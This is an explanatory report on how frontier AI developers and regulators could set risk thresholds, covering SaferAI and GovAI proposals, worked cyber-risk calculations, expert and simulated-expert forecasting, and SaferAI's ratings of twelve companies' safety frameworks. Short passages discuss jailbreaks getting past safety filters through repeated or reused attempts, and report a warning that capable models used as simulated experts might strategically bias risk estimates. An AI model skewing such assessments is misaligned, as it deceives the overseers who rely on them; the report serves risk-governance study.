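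The developer measures both indicators during training and after release, because better prompts or tools can make a model more dangerous without further training. Testers should try as hard as attackers would to draw out the model's abilities, and outsiders should check the tests. If the developer cannot reach a required KCI, it must stop development until it can. Campos and colleagues want most of the modelling finished before the final training run, to keep commercial pressure to meet a release date from influencing this decision. Developers can use scaling laws, which relate computing power to performance, to predict which KRI thresholds a model will cross and start early on safeguards that take a long time to build.

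GovAI's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a very similar chain, which it calls the "indirect" use of a risk threshold. A company sets a limit on harm and uses risk models to find the abilities at which risk would exceed it. Those abilities become its capability thresholds. The company then identifies safety measures that would bring the risk back down. In other industries, companies more often compare a risk estimate directly with the limit, although US nuclear regulators also use risk thresholds to determine which safety measures are adequate.

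In SaferAI's proposal, the risk threshold and the risk model determine the capability and safeguard thresholds, whereas in GovAI's the result of the calculation only informs where a company sets its capability thresholds, alongside other considerations. SaferAI also sets a measurable target for safeguards, while GovAI uses the risk model to pick the safety measures. A measurable target has an advantage when attackers adapt. If they learn to get around an agreed filter, a company that installed it still complies with a list of measures, but it would fail a test of how many attacks the filter stops.

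### Why any two quantities fix the third

Suppose that 20 groups a year use a model to attempt a very damaging cyberattack, and that the model raises each group's chance of success by 0.5 percentage points. The developer accepts at most a 1% chance per year that an attack succeeds because of the model. Without safeguards, the model adds an average of 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or roughly a 10% chance of one. Safeguards must therefore remove about 90% of the added risk.

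In general:

added risk = number of groups × added chance per group × share that safeguards miss

Once an analyst has fixed the number of groups, any two of the other quantities determine the third. If the model adds 1 point instead of 0.5, safeguards must stop 95%. If the best available safeguards stop only 80%, the model may add at most 0.25 points. A developer that releases the 0.5-point model with safeguards that stop only 80% has accepted a 2% yearly chance, even if its announced limit is lower.

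| Added chance of success per group | Added attacks per year without safeguards | Share safeguards must stop | Share they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 0.05 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 points | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 point | 0.2 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 points | 1 | 99% | 1% |

Each doubling of the added chance halves the share of attacks that safeguards may miss, and lower miss rates take more tests to verify. A tester needs 29 independent attempts, all unsuccessful, to show with 95% confidence that safeguards miss no more than 10% of attacks, and about 300 to show that they miss no more than 1%.

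Few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so Campos and colleagues expect developers mostly to take their safeguards as given and limit what the model can do, like the developer above whose safeguards stop only 80%.

### The Cybench example

Campos and colleagues illustrate a pair of thresholds with a fictional example that uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. If a model scores 60%, the developer must maintain "cyber security level 3" to keep the risk of a certain amount of economic damage below 1% per year. They add in a footnote that such links are still hard to establish with current methods.

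As written, the damage limit applies to the risk of "economic damages below $500M", which would restrict small losses and leave large ones unlimited. It is presumably meant to apply to damage of $500 million or more.

The security levels come from a report by the research organisation RAND and describe how well a developer protects a model from theft. Level 3 should stop attackers such as cybercrime syndicates. But a criminal who can pay to use the model does not need to steal it, so a limit on all the damage it enables would also require a KCI for misuse by customers.

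The score quickly became outdated. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that leading models solved about 20% of the challenges in early 2025, and that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 55% to 60% by that October. AI World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 then came close to 100% and Claude Mythos Preview reached it. Anthropic had already declared the test saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to track their progress. Under the fictional rule, leading models would now need security level 3, but a model far more dangerous than the first one to score 60% would face no stricter requirement.

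### Sharing a risk budget

Campos and colleagues compare the risk threshold to a budget that a developer spends as it builds models. A developer that wants to improve its models' coding might assign a larger share of that budget to cyberattacks. Suppose the 1% limit in the worked example has to cover all risks, and the developer assigns 0.6% to cyberattacks, 0.3% to biological weapons and 0.1% to loss of control. The 0.5-point model then needs safeguards that stop 94% of the added cyber risk instead of 90%.

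Older models that remain in use also take up part of the budget. If they already account for 0.4 of the 0.6 percentage points, the new model has only 0.2 left and needs safeguards that stop 98%.

Adding up shares makes sense only if they cover harms of similar severity, so a developer whose models could contribute to both cyberattacks and pandemics would need a separate budget for each level of severity.

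The division of the budget also affects who gains from better safeguards. Campos and colleagues want experts to guide the division, taking into account the benefits of each capability and the developer's strategic priorities, which are partly commercial. If a developer found a better way to prevent biological misuse, it could use the freed part of the budget for a more profitable coding model, which would keep it within the budget but make the public no safer.

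### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

To fill in such figures, a developer needs risk models that connect test scores to harm. SaferAI's pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked one benchmark to one part of an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) then set out a general six-step method. SaferAI applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

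Each of the nine scenarios combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The expected damage per year is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes, times the chance of success, times the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of succeeding at each necessary stage, such as breaking in, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines. The researchers took these stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods.

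One scenario covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Without AI, ten criminal groups each make about 200 attacks a year, of which 6.4% succeed. Each successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, since only about 30% of victims pay a ransom. The total cost is about $102 million a year.

The researchers then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could complete a given benchmark task. They used tasks from Cybench and from BountyBench, which consists of real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert provided up to 50 estimates for the small-firm ransomware scenario, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. The experts then discussed their estimates with one another and revised them.

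This took too long to repeat for every scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The models suggest that the AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and that AI able to complete both benchmarks would increase it further. Expected damage fell for ransomware attacks on large companies and for state espionage, but this may be an artefact. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline estimates, which lowered the averages.

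The ranges are wide. For ransomware attacks on smaller firms, the simulated experts' answers give these estimates of yearly damage:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Completes both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the late-2025 range is about 200 times the bottom. If a regulator limited expected damage from such attacks to $500 million a year, the limit would fall inside both ranges, and no one could tell from the model whether the risk was acceptable. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

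A risk threshold usually limits the chance that damage exceeds some amount, so it also needs a different figure from SaferAI's ranges, which describe uncertainty about average yearly damage. The researchers acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer a probability of this kind, and that experts find extreme losses hard to estimate.

The most important gap for SaferAI's own framework is that the risk models leave out safeguards. They assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's dangerous abilities, because jailbreaks still work on frontier models. The researchers suggest multiplying the risk by the chance that an attacker gains this access, but they do not estimate that chance. SaferAI has therefore built much of what a developer needs to set a KRI threshold, but not the calculation for setting the matching KCI. The researchers also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

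GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates the chance of a loss above a given size. It focuses on worms (programs that spread between computers by themselves) that destroy data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya. The main bottleneck is writing "elite exploits", which take control of widely used software without any action by the user. In a small pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI made the ability to write elite exploits widely available.

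A regulator could compare such a probability directly with a limit. But the experts disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most, so the survey provides no firm basis for a KCI either.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) builds on SaferAI's method to account for how a developer releases a model. It multiplies the harm that AI adds by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for a model that anyone can download. For example, if limiting access to vetted customers had a factor of 0.2, it would remove 80% of the added harm.

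A KCI requires that kind of number, but Anterola and colleagues chose their values themselves, as illustrations. They report that their evidence is strongest for the total cost of cybercrime and weakest for the effect of release conditions. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a defensible threshold.

### Attack scenarios and Bayesian networks

In their September 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's scenarios with a method that *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposed in January. The method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each factor depends on its causes. Its case study is phishing, where AI can help attackers send more fraudulent messages and make them more convincing and more personal, but can also improve countermeasures.

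An assessor can update such a network as evidence arrives. Suppose assessors think there is a 20% chance that a new model gives phishing gangs substantial help. They put the chance that risk exceeds the threshold at 30% if the model gives that help and 2% if it doesn't, which makes 7.6% overall. They then run a test that a helpful model would pass 80% of the time and an unhelpful one 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it gives substantial help rises to 50%, and the chance that risk exceeds the threshold rises to 16%. A rule that required an audit when the second chance was above 10% would now apply.

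SaferAI also represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks. The main difference is that SaferAI follows one type of attack from start to finish and estimates its cost, while the January proposal models the wider system, including defenders, to judge whether the risk crosses a limit.

| | Scenario-based estimation | Bayesian network for setting thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Selected attacks, divided into steps | Factors that together determine the threat |
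| Main result | Expected damage per year | Probability that risk crosses a threshold |
| Defences | Fixed in SaferAI's current models | Factors in the network |
| Useful for | Finding the steps where AI helps attackers most | Triggering a pause or an audit |
| Main difficulty | Covering enough scenarios | Estimating enough probabilities |

The number of probabilities needed in a Bayesian network grows quickly with the number of causes a factor has. A factor with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of causes, while a factor with ten needs 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they do not directly capture attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other.

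The January proposal is better suited to setting a KCI because its network already includes safeguards. A developer could strengthen the safeguards in the network until the risk fell below the threshold, then use that strength as its target. But the proposal only illustrates a method and sets no definitive threshold, whereas SaferAI has published figures that other experts can check and dispute.

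A developer may need to judge both whether a system has crossed a threshold and which safeguard works best. Jackson and colleagues point out that these are different questions, and that a single model built to answer both may distort the results.

### Where the chain breaks

Every step from a test score to a risk limit can fail, and the tests are failing fastest because models are reaching the maximum score, which sets only a lower limit on their ability. If full marks on a test correspond to an added 0.5 points in the worked example, a model that achieves them could add 0.5 points or 5, so safeguards would have to stop anywhere from 90% to 99% of the added risk. In December 2025, SaferAI still treated AI that could complete Cybench as hypothetical, but Mythos Preview completed it within about half a year.

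Replacement tests may not last much longer. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes new benchmarks from the testing lab Irregular and others, and quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations designed to stay difficult for years are saturated within months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since performed well above that trend.

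AISI also runs simulated cyberattacks, which resemble real operations more closely than separate puzzles do. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version of Mythos has completed them all. If a developer follows SaferAI's advice and sets its KRI thresholds before training, the chosen test may be obsolete by the time the model is ready.

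Models with equal benchmark scores may not be equally dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics of Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview point to GPT-5.5's similar results on a range of cyber benchmarks. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether Anthropic overstated the danger of Mythos Preview or others underestimated the danger of GPT-5.5.

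Some parts of an attack have no good test. SaferAI's researchers used Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations, because its cryptography challenges give some indication of how well attackers could encrypt a victim's files, but they concede that the fit is poor. Where Cybench and BountyBench are both relevant, the choice between them also matters, because the human experts' risk estimates rose more steeply with task difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench.

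Safeguard tests can also mislead by measuring the wrong quantity. A jailbreak benchmark might measure the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, but the worked example depends on the share of attacking groups that safeguards stop. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests, and each group makes 20 independent attempts to get one useful answer. Only about 12% of the groups would fail every time. To stop 90% of the groups, the filter would have to block about 99.5% of requests.

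Against real attackers, the filter may be weaker than the calculation suggests, because a group that finds a working jailbreak can reuse or sell it. It may also be stronger, because a group may need dozens of useful answers and the developer may ban its account before it gets them. Testers who can keep trying and change their approach would give a developer a more realistic KCI than a fixed list of prompts would.

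Better tests cannot make up for missing scenarios, which make any total a lower bound. SaferAI's researchers favoured attacks that have been common in the past and removed combinations they thought unrealistic, such as amateur hackers attacking critical infrastructure. This is sensible when modelling today's crime, but it may exclude attacks that AI makes possible for the first time. The researchers recognise this difficulty. If nobody carries out a certain attack today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and the forecast stays at zero whatever the multiplier.

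For example, none of the nine scenarios involves a self-spreading worm. Yet GovAI's survey suggests that worms alone could add billions of dollars a year in expected damage if AI made elite exploits widely available.

Experts fill the remaining gaps with their own estimates, which vary a great deal. In SaferAI's study, one expert's estimate for a factor with AI was three times lower than the baseline without AI, perhaps because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of task difficulty. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's average expressed more uncertainty, as one might expect, but for others, distance from the average and uncertainty were almost unrelated.

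Simulated experts are cheaper than human ones and agree with one another more, but their agreement may only mean that the five personas were too similar. Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to use language models to estimate the danger of language models, and warn that more capable systems might strategically bias the results.

Disagreement among experts affects how strong a developer's safeguards need to be. In the worked example, suppose half the experts think a certain test score means a model adds 0.25 points to each group's chance of success, and the other half think it adds 2.5 points. The first half would require safeguards that stop 80% of the added risk, and the second half 98%. Averaging their estimates of the model's effect gives a requirement of about 96%, which half the experts would still consider too weak.

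## How far a risk threshold should decide

A developer whose experts disagree this widely still has to decide whether to release its model. GovAI and SaferAI both want the developer to compare the estimated risk with a limit, but they differ on what should happen if the estimate exceeds it.

### Informing a decision or determining it

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, GovAI recommends that thresholds "inform, but not determine" decisions while risk estimates are unreliable. A developer whose risk estimate is above the limit could still decide to go ahead after considering it together with capability tests, expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having a second safeguard in case the first fails. Similarly, a company that uses a risk threshold to set its capability thresholds may keep a capability threshold that the estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability has large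 benefits or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates.

SaferAI treats the limit as binding, and Campos and colleagues would halt development until safeguards can keep the risk below it. Senior managers would follow go/no-go rules, and a chief risk officer would challenge their decisions but not make them.

Suppose the limit is 1% a year, the estimate is 1.5%, and no better safeguard is available. Under SaferAI's rule the developer must stop, while under GovAI's it may continue if other considerations outweigh the estimate. GovAI expects these considerations to include the company's exposure to lawsuits and whether a competitor will soon release a similar model. A limit is supposed to withstand this kind of commercial pressure, so a threshold that only informs the decision may do little to restrain a developer.

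SaferAI's rule has the opposite weakness, because it can bind a developer to a wrong number. SaferAI does not yet recommend basing decisions on the exact figures from its own cyber risk models. An error in a risk model also carries over into every test target the developer derives from it.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. GovAI wants risk thresholds to carry more weight as estimates improve, and asks companies to start experimenting with them now. SaferAI's obligation to stop applies even before estimates improve, although Campos and colleagues accept that proper risk management will need better ones. In their January 2026 proposal, Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley argue for using numbers in the meantime because people can then tell when they are approaching a threshold. Numerical thresholds would provide that benefit even if they only informed decisions.

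### Why the estimates are unreliable

AI has caused few incidents from which to calculate a rate of severe harm, and existing records are hard to use. Jackson and colleagues report that the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part in an attack, and that damage estimates vary greatly between sources.

The absence of disasters is only weak evidence that a risk is low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk. The bound is loose. If the yearly chance of an attack were constant, 20 years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only chances above about 14% a year. Ruling out chances above 1% would take roughly 300 years without an attack. AI may also be changing the chance, which would make past years a poor guide to the next.

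GovAI adds that the risks from rare, extreme events and from dangers nobody has thought of are generally hard to estimate. They are even harder to estimate for AI because researchers understand little about how the systems work and why they fail.

The available evidence is also split between companies and governments. A developer knows what its model can do and how customers use it, while governments have intelligence about potential attackers and weak points in society's defences. In the earlier cyberattack example, the developer might know that its model adds 0.5 percentage points to each group's chance of success and that its safeguards remove 90% of that added risk. The remaining added risk is 0.25% a year if five groups attempt an attack each year, and about 2.5% if 50 do. The developer cannot tell whether it exceeds a 1% limit without knowing how many groups will try, which perhaps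 only an intelligence agency can estimate.

### How well experts and models forecast

Nobody can directly check an estimate of catastrophic risk, so researchers test forecasters on related questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, set up panels of language models that play experts with different backgrounds. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. On three benchmarks, the estimates of the two leading models they tested had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores, where 1 is perfect. The average error was about five percentage points.

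The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Each simulated expert also gave a range of plausible values, and these ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is similar to the situation of anyone assessing a new frontier model.

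Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human-expert studies with simulated panels, which agreed with the humans on most quantities but diverged on long-range forecasts and open-ended counts. SaferAI's cyber study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which Fritz co-wrote, found a similar pattern. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers, which are also needed to estimate total risk, were up to 70% lower.

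Forecasts of catastrophe itself vary more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate the chance that AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity. In September 2026 their median forecast was 6% by the end of 2050, and individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human experts had given 2% on a similar question a few months earlier. Spread evenly over the period, the models' median is about 0.25% a year and the experts' figure about 0.08%, so a worldwide limit of 0.1% a year would fall between them.

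The models' estimate of the chance within the next 12 months is only 0.01%, so most of the risk they forecast comes from later years, and probably from systems that nobody can test yet.

One reason to take these forecasts seriously is that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, on the institute's benchmark of forecasting skill. But Jackson and colleagues note that such benchmarks do not yet cover the specialised questions on which AI risk models depend. A good record on other questions is weak evidence of accuracy about a catastrophe in 2050, and nobody can score that forecast until it is too late to use it.

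### Median, mean or upper end

Raman and colleagues consider comparing the average or the upper end of a risk estimate with the threshold. A developer could also use the median. Suppose assessors give a median risk of 0.2% a year and a 95th percentile of 5%. This means they think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below 0.2% and has a 5% chance of exceeding 5%.

Suppose also that the estimate is roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. The curve's standard deviation is σ = ln(5 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 1.645, or about 1.96. The mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which gives 1.36%. Capping values at 100%, the highest possible probability, lowers the mean to about 1.3%.

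| Statistic | Yearly risk | Result against a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 0.004% | Pass |
| Median | 0.2% | Pass |
| Mean | 1.3% | Fail |
| 95th percentile | 5% | Fail |

A threshold of "1% a year" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which statistic of the risk estimate, such as the median, must stay below 1%. On these figures, the median is only 0.2%, but there is about a one in five chance that the true risk is above the limit.

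The mean is the natural choice for a regulator who cares about how often catastrophes happen. If there is a nine in ten chance that a model's yearly risk is 0.1% and a one in ten chance that it is 10%, the mean is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.09%, which is the overall chance of a catastrophe next year. The median is 0.1%, and it would still be 0.1% if the worse possibility were 50%.

The drawback of the mean is that it depends heavily on the extreme values, which assessors know least about. If the 95th percentile in the lognormal example were 10% instead of 5%, the mean would rise to about 2.5% while the median stayed the same. Two panels that agreed about the most plausible outcomes could therefore report very different means.

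A regulator that wants a margin of safety can use the 95th percentile. GovAI thinks the margin should be larger for harms that are more severe and harder to reverse. But the developer in the example would have to reduce the risk by four fifths to pass on the 95th percentile, compared with just over a fifth to pass on the mean. It could also pass on the 95th percentile by narrowing the range, either with better evidence or by finding more confident assessors. Since the simulated experts' ranges so often missed the true score, a regulator that uses an upper percentile should first check the assessors' ranges on questions with known answers.

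The choice between median and mean already matters in practice. For ransomware attacks on smaller firms, the estimates of SaferAI's human experts gave a distribution of total risk so skewed that the mean was higher than three quarters of the values. If a limit had been set anywhere between the median and the mean, the risk would have been within the limit when measured by the median but over it when measured by the mean.

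SaferAI also cites evidence that experts who are asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value. In the lognormal example, the most likely value is about 1/300 of the mean, so a regulator who compared best guesses with the limit would badly underestimate the risk. SaferAI avoids this by also asking each expert for a range, fitting a distribution to it, and combining the distributions by simulation.

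### Consequences short of a stop

A regulator could account for uncertainty without adopting GovAI's looser rule, by keeping the threshold binding and applying it to the upper end of the estimated risk range, so that doubt counts against the developer. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this by requiring a safety margin, which company frameworks often lack, according to Ziosi and colleagues. But current ranges are so wide that a strict limit on the 95th percentile might rule out nearly every frontier model, including some that are safe enough.

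GovAI suggests several consequences that fall between ignoring an estimate and stopping work. A developer whose estimate exceeds the threshold might have to notify its board of directors or the regulator. The board or regulator could then be able to veto the decision, or the developer might need permission before it continues. Exceeding the threshold could also trigger further in-depth tests, possibly with outside evaluators.

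A developer could face several thresholds with different consequences. The scheme below is hypothetical and uses the same 1% limit throughout.

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 95th percentile above 1% | Further tests by outside evaluators |
| Mean above 1% | Release only with the regulator's permission |
| Median above 1% | No release until the risk falls |

The scheme would require outside tests and the regulator's permission for the model in the example, but it would not forbid the model's release outright. Such a scheme is appealing because weak evidence leads only to a light requirement. If an estimate turns out to be far too high, an unnecessary round of testing is a much smaller burden than an unnecessary halt.

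The milder consequences of exceeding a risk threshold also have limits. Notifying the board changes nothing if the directors want the release as much as the managers do. A veto works only if the regulator acts in time, whereas a permission requirement delays the release until the regulator decides. Both need officials who can judge a risk model. Further tests can reduce uncertainty about what an AI model can do, but they cannot show how many groups will try to misuse it.

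A decision to allow a release may also go out of date. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop mostly agreed that assessors should revise risk models when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. A much more capable model or a new kind of attack would be a reason to reassess the risk. Assessors would record the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it, so that they could quickly find the assumptions that new information had overturned.

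### The incentive to underestimate

A developer has a stronger incentive to produce a low risk estimate when its decisions depend more on a risk threshold. GovAI notes that this incentive is clearest when the estimate directly determines whether a release goes ahead, and weaker but still present when the estimate only helps to set a capability threshold.

A developer can stay under a risk threshold without falsifying anything, by reporting the median, leaving out a scenario that is hard to model, or choosing the more optimistic of two expert panels. Given the gap between SaferAI's human and simulated experts, the choice of panel alone could determine whether the estimate exceeds the threshold.

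GovAI proposes having a separate assessor estimate the probability of each of the five stages of a biological attack. This makes deliberate manipulation harder, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the assessors share. If each estimate were 25% too low, the overall probability, which is the product of the five, would be only about 24% of the true figure (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24).

Splitting the work also makes it easier to mistakenly treat linked stages as independent. If each of five stages looks 30% likely to succeed on its own, multiplying the figures gives 0.24%. But if success at the first stage raises the chance at each later one to 60%, the true figure is 0.3 × 0.6⁴, or 3.9%, about 16 times higher. SaferAI's method reduces this problem by asking experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. A developer that chooses the scenarios and stages still keeps much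 of its influence over the result.

GovAI also proposes that developers involve more assessors, from more varied backgrounds and from outside the company. Outside assessors may still depend on the developer. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. They list possible safeguards, including pooled funding, a roster of auditors that the regulator manages and rotates, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

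Those measures would reduce the developer's influence over its assessors, but the assessors would still depend on it for access. Tests of a model's outputs alone tend to miss risks, while deeper access could expose trade secrets or make theft easier. Few organisations have the expertise and computing power for rigorous assessments, so a rotating list of assessors might be very short.

Language models could make independent checks much cheaper. Lorenz and Fritz point out that anyone can rerun a simulated panel with different evidence, assumptions or models, which would help outsiders see how much an estimate depends on the developer's choices. But a regulator that relied on such panels would be using products of the industry it is meant to check. All four models behind the September catastrophe forecasts came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

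The remaining remedy is for regulators to check companies' estimates or produce their own. Regulators have no product to sell and can draw on intelligence that developers lack, but they need companies to tell them what the models can do and how people use them. Governments may also have reasons to prefer a low estimate, for instance if they want their own companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals.

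Companies may hesitate to hand over alarming findings, because a developer that reports a dangerous scenario before it has a safeguard in place could face lawsuits or damage to its reputation. The workshop's participants suggested legal protection for good-faith reports and an independent body to receive them. Their model was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to share safety data directly with their regulator. Such a body could give regulators better evidence for their own estimates, but it would still depend on companies to look for the dangers and report them.

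## SaferAI's ratings of developers' frameworks

Anyone can read a developer's safety framework and see whether it states a limit, though outsiders can rarely check the developer's risk estimates. SaferAI has scored companies on this and related points since 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports SaferAI's most detailed results, covering the twelve companies that had published frameworks under the Seoul commitments.

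### How the scoring works

The ratings use 65 criteria grouped into four dimensions, and each dimension is worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers and models the harm they could do. Risk analysis and evaluation covers whether the company sets a risk tolerance and translates it into thresholds for capabilities and safeguards. Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and how the company monitors them. Risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. SaferAI took the criteria from its own risk management framework, by Campos and colleagues.

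SaferAI scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. 0% means the framework does not mention the practice, 50% means it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means nothing could be improved. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it.

The criteria within each dimension have different weights. In SaferAI's mid-2025 scores, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), covering the risks known from the literature counts for 5% of the overall score. It is worth half of a group of criteria that makes up 40% of its dimension, and the dimension is worth a quarter of the overall score. Having outside experts qualified to look for unknown risks counts for about 0.5%.

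One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked that the first two had treated all the companies alike. SaferAI published its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, with quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement, which came to over 100,000 words in total. A company that disagrees with its rating can point to the sentence it thinks SaferAI misread.

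### From the first ratings to the current ones

SaferAI released its first ratings in October 2024. Its founder, Siméon Campos, told Chow in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that he wanted to develop a clear standard for how companies handle risk. The October ratings were out of five, and xAI's was the lowest. SaferAI's post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that all the companies were far from the "strong" grade, which began above four.

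The first round used every relevant public document, including research papers and model cards (the reports that companies publish about individual models). The second round, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered in July 2025, introduced the 65 criteria and the percentage scale, and assessed only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a paper may describe something a company did once. For example, Anthropic published research in 2022 on open-ended searches for new dangers, but its framework did not promise to continue them, so the company received no credit for them. The narrower scope also stops large companies from gaining an advantage just by publishing more.

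Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in the second round than in the first. SaferAI had changed both the evidence and the scale it used, so the drop does not show that either company had become less careful.

The study's scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic had released five later versions by July 2026. Meta and Google DeepMind issued new frameworks in April 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, and by September, when it posted the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, its website listed the ratings under the name "Tracker". The figures below describe the 2025 frameworks.

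### Scores for twelve frameworks

| Company | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk identification | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21% | 26% | 49% | 41% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 32% | 35% | 38% | 33% |
| G42 | 18% | 17% | 38% | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 27% | 23% | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 22% | 11% | 27% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 24% | 28% | 18% |
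| Amazon | 16% | 11% | 22% | 23% | 18% |
| xAI | 21% | 22% | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 11% | 14% | 23% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 14% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 17% | 8% | 10% |
| Cohere | 5% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 8% |
| Median | 17% | 16% | 20% | 21% | 18% |
| Best of every peer | 28% | 47% | 75% | 54% | 51% |

The last row shows the "peer ceiling", Stelling and colleagues' term for the score a company would get if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. At 51%, it is nearly three times the median, so companies could improve a lot by copying each other. The ceiling is highest for governance, where AI companies can imitate the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had. It is lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, at 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for setting and measuring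 limits on AI risk may not exist yet.

The 28% is probably too low. It equals OpenAI's score in that dimension, which would be correct only if no company had outscored OpenAI on any of the criteria. But Meta scored higher on risk tolerance, Google DeepMind scored higher on justifying its pairs of thresholds, and G42 scored 90% on one security criterion where OpenAI scored 10%. The overall figure of 51% is probably too low as well, because it is the average of the four ceilings. Companies could therefore learn more from each other about risk analysis than the study implies, although they could not copy a risk tolerance that includes a probability, because none of them has one.

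### What the companies wrote about risk tolerance

Of the twelve companies, only Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%) scored above 10% on setting a risk tolerance. None of the twelve expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability.

On one criterion, SaferAI rates whether a company has at least described its risk tolerance in words for every type of risk. Meta scored 75% because its framework lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each domain, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50% because it gives a number of deaths and a dollar amount for catastrophic misuse but has no equivalent for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase and says that it has no criteria for accepting risk from misalignment.

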